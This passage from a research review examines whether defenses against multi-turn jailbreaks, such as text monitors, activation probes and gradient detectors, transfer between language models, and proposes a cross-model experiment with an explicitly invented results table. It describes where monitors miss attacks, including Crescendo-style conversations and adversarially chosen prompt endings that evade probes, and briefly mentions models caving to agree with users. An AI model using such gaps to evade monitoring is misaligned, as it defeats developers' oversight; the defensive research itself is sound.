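Borrowing data from model A to defend model B can still be the better choice. If attacks succeed 80% of the time against A and 2% of the time against B, 1,000 rollouts against each yield 800 successful conversations with A and 20 with B. Even if a conversation with A helped to defend B only a tenth as much as a conversation with B, the 800 would help as much as 80 conversations with B. The developer would still want the 20, since they show weaknesses that B actually has.

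### Putting a monitor in front of a different model

A monitor that reads text is more likely to keep working when the target model changes, because its training labels stay correct whichever assistant wrote the replies.

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on conversations with GPT-5.2, then used it to defend Gemini 3.1 Pro without retraining it. They allowed the live attacker up to 25 attempts per goal. TurnGate lowered the attack success rate both on MTID's test goals and on HarmBench, where the harmful requests as well as the target model were new to it. The researchers plot these reductions but don't state them as numbers.

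This is the most direct evidence that a monitor for multi-turn attacks can move between targets, but it leaves out how well a monitor trained on Gemini's own conversations would have done and how many harmless Gemini conversations TurnGate would have interrupted. If TurnGate flagged Gemini's replies because their style differed from its training data, it would block more attacks and more harmless conversations, and the test would count only the blocked attacks.

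TurnGate was less accurate on a subject it hadn't been trained on. On harmless chemistry conversations, a version trained on chemistry wrongly blocked 2.6%, while one trained on cybersecurity blocked 26.1%. On harmless cybersecurity conversations, the cybersecurity version wrongly blocked 7.1% and the chemistry version 13.7%. Both versions also missed more attacks outside their own subject, so they were worse at telling attacks from harmless conversations there, not simply more cautious.

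The results for new kinds of harm were mixed. TurnGate reduced attack success in 10 of 12 categories taken from three other benchmarks, with especially large reductions for illegal goods and physical harm, but it made no difference for economic harm or malware. Shen and colleagues suggest that the monitor struggles when the risks are far from the technical attacks it trained on. That may explain the result for economic harm, but half of MTID is about cybersecurity, so malware should have been close to its training data. The wording of the requests or the attacker's route to them may matter more than the subject.

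TurnGate also helped against a different attack, Multi-Agent Jailbreak, though less than against the attacker it had trained on. That test also switched the subject, from chemistry to cybersecurity or the reverse, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the drop.

### Detectors that read the model's activations

Some detectors read the numbers inside the target model instead of the text. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations a at one layer by a list of weights w and adds the results:

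score = w · a + b

A high score means that the input looks like an attack. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the target has already computed the activations. But the probe can't be used directly on a different model, which may have a different number of activations. Even if the number is the same, there is no reason to expect the 500th activation to mean the same thing in both models.

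*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports training probes on the replies of Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models and comparing their weights. The cosine between any two probes was below 0.02 in absolute value. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for such models, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so the probes were about as similar as random directions. This doesn't mean that the models represent harm differently, since two models can encode the same concept in unrelated coordinates.

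Results differ for closely related models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

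The direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successor models. The old probes still worked because the activations had turned partly toward directions in which the prompts hardly differ. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a developer who reuses a probe should expect its faults to carry over.

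This is encouraging for a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same model, at least for single prompts. It is less encouraging if the fine-tuning is a defense like circuit breakers or X-Boundary, which deliberately changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, probes transferred in the opposite direction, from chat models to their base models, reached an AUC of only about 0.7. Those probes read replies instead of requests, which may also have affected the result.

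### Translating a probe between models

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, translate the probe from one model's grid to the other's. They run the same 600 ordinary sentences through both models and subtract each model's average. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the resulting activations for sentence i, they look for the rotation R that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖²

The new model's probe is then R w. The sentences don't need labels. Across 30 pairings of six models, translated probes kept between 94% and 99.5% of their above-chance accuracy on three tests that depend only on the prompt. On XSTest, for example, the AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the new model.

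Translation worked less well when the label depended on what the model would do. In one test, probes predicted whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.78 for a native probe to 0.71 for a translated one, and from 0.82 to 0.62 with another type of probe. This is partly because the models give in on different prompts, so the old labels are wrong for the new model. A probe that detects whether a reader is trying to learn the novel's ending might therefore transfer from A to B, while one that predicts whether the assistant is about to reveal it might not.

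When an attacker could try 20 different endings for a prompt to evade detection, translated probes caught 50% to 64% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, while native probes caught 83%. None of the tests used a live multi-turn attack.

Training a new probe is usually simpler than translating an old one. A publisher that still has its conversations with A can run their text through B, record B's activations and train a new probe with the old labels. On the four main tests, a translated probe was about as good as a native probe trained on between 4 and 57 labeled examples. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining when the original texts are available. Translation is for cases where they aren't, perhaps because privacy rules required the developer to delete them.

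### Multi-turn attacks are hard even without a change of model

These tests changed the models but kept the inputs much the same. Google DeepMind instead varied the inputs when it tested probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in work that led to probes in its public products. The probe selected in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* missed 8.6% of short cyberattack requests but 26.3% of multi-turn attacks. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

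The training set may be part of the reason, since only 41 of its 3,175 examples were multi-turn attacks. The researchers also chose a threshold that strongly favors avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic. A simpler probe missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations. The researchers say their work doesn't fully solve multi-turn data or jailbreaks. A developer who moved such a probe to another model would still have that problem, in addition to any performance lost in the move.

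Gradient-based detection has done worse. GradSafe, a method for single prompts, pretends that the model is about to answer "Sure" and computes how its weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. This list of changes is the gradient. Harmful prompts tend to push certain weights in a similar direction, so the method compares each prompt's gradient with an average from known harmful prompts:

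score = cos(gradient for this prompt, average harmful gradient)

Sheta and colleagues applied this to the user's messages in whole conversations, scoring one message or several at a time and keeping the highest score. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one message at a time separated the human-written attacks in MHJ from real chats with an AUC of 0.81. For successful Crescendo attacks on the same model, the AUC was 0.50. With three messages at a time it was 0.31, meaning the attacks usually looked more innocent than real chats. Crescendo's polite questions contain little that resembles a harmful request, and the method doesn't use the model's replies.

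The researchers then rebuilt the detector for Qwen2.5-7B, with a new harmful average and a new choice of weights. Its AUC on the human-written attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. Scoring the whole conversation at once was the best setting on Qwen, though it had been the worst or nearly the worst on Llama. Rebuilding a detector by the same method therefore does not guarantee that it will work on another model.

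The threshold didn't transfer either. One chosen for Llama flagged between 39% and 83% of harmless chats with Qwen, depending on how many messages the detector read at once. It had already failed on Llama. The researchers had set it using chats written by a language model and it flagged 9% of those, but it flagged 91% of real chats.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

Researchers could measure how much weaker a defense is when its training data comes from attacks on a different model. They could take several models and use each one both as a source of attack conversations and as a model to defend. Three models would require nine training runs, one for each combination of source and defended model.

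Each source model should supply the same number of conversations, on the same goals and from the same attackers, with one model writing all the corrected replies. If the researchers kept only successful attacks, they would have to use only goals on which attacks succeeded against every source. Otherwise a weak source would cover more goals, and its data might look better for that reason alone. After training, a live attacker that took no part in making the data should attack each model with the same budget, because replaying old messages would test each model against attacks written for a particular source. The researchers should also measure how often each model wrongly refuses harmless multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks.

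These are invented attack success rates for such an experiment:

| Source of the training data | Defended model A | Defended model B | Defended model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack data | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| A | **20%** | 25% | 14% |
| B | 30% | **15%** | 12% |
| C | 28% | 18% | **8%** |

The bold diagonal shows each model trained on its own conversations. Among the models trained on A's data, C has the lowest attack success rate, at 14%, but C was also the hardest to attack before training. The drop in each model's rate is therefore a better measure of how much the data helped. A's data lowered C's rate by 6 points, half the 12-point drop from C's own data. C's data lowered B's rate by 22 points, 88% of the 25-point drop from B's own data.

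A column alone can't show whether a model's own data are better because they match it or because that model is simply a good source. To separate these, write a(i, j) for the success rate against model j after training on data from model i. For each pair of models, the advantage of matching is

½ [ a(i, j) + a(j, i) − a(i, i) − a(j, j) ]

Each source appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does each defended model. A source that helps everyone cancels out, as does a model that everyone can break. In this example the advantage is 10 points for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 3.5 for B and C. (The cancellation is exact only if the effects add up, which they can't when a rate is close to zero.)

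If the advantage is near zero for every pair, developers can share attack data freely and should choose the source that yields the most variety for the money. If it is large, each model needs its own data. Small differences will be hard to detect. With 200 test goals per cell and independent results, the 3.5-point figure for B and C would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. Using 1,000 goals per cell would reduce it to about 1.1.

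The same grid can be used for monitors, by training a monitor on one model's conversations and placing it in front of another model. Each cell then needs both the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless conversations blocked. The TurnGate test on Gemini did not include both.

A developer could do better than the diagonal, because its conversations were all generated before the training. Another row could be added in which half of them are replaced with attacks on the partly trained model. Comparing that row with the diagonal would measure how much old data weakens the defense, in the same units as the loss from using data from another model.
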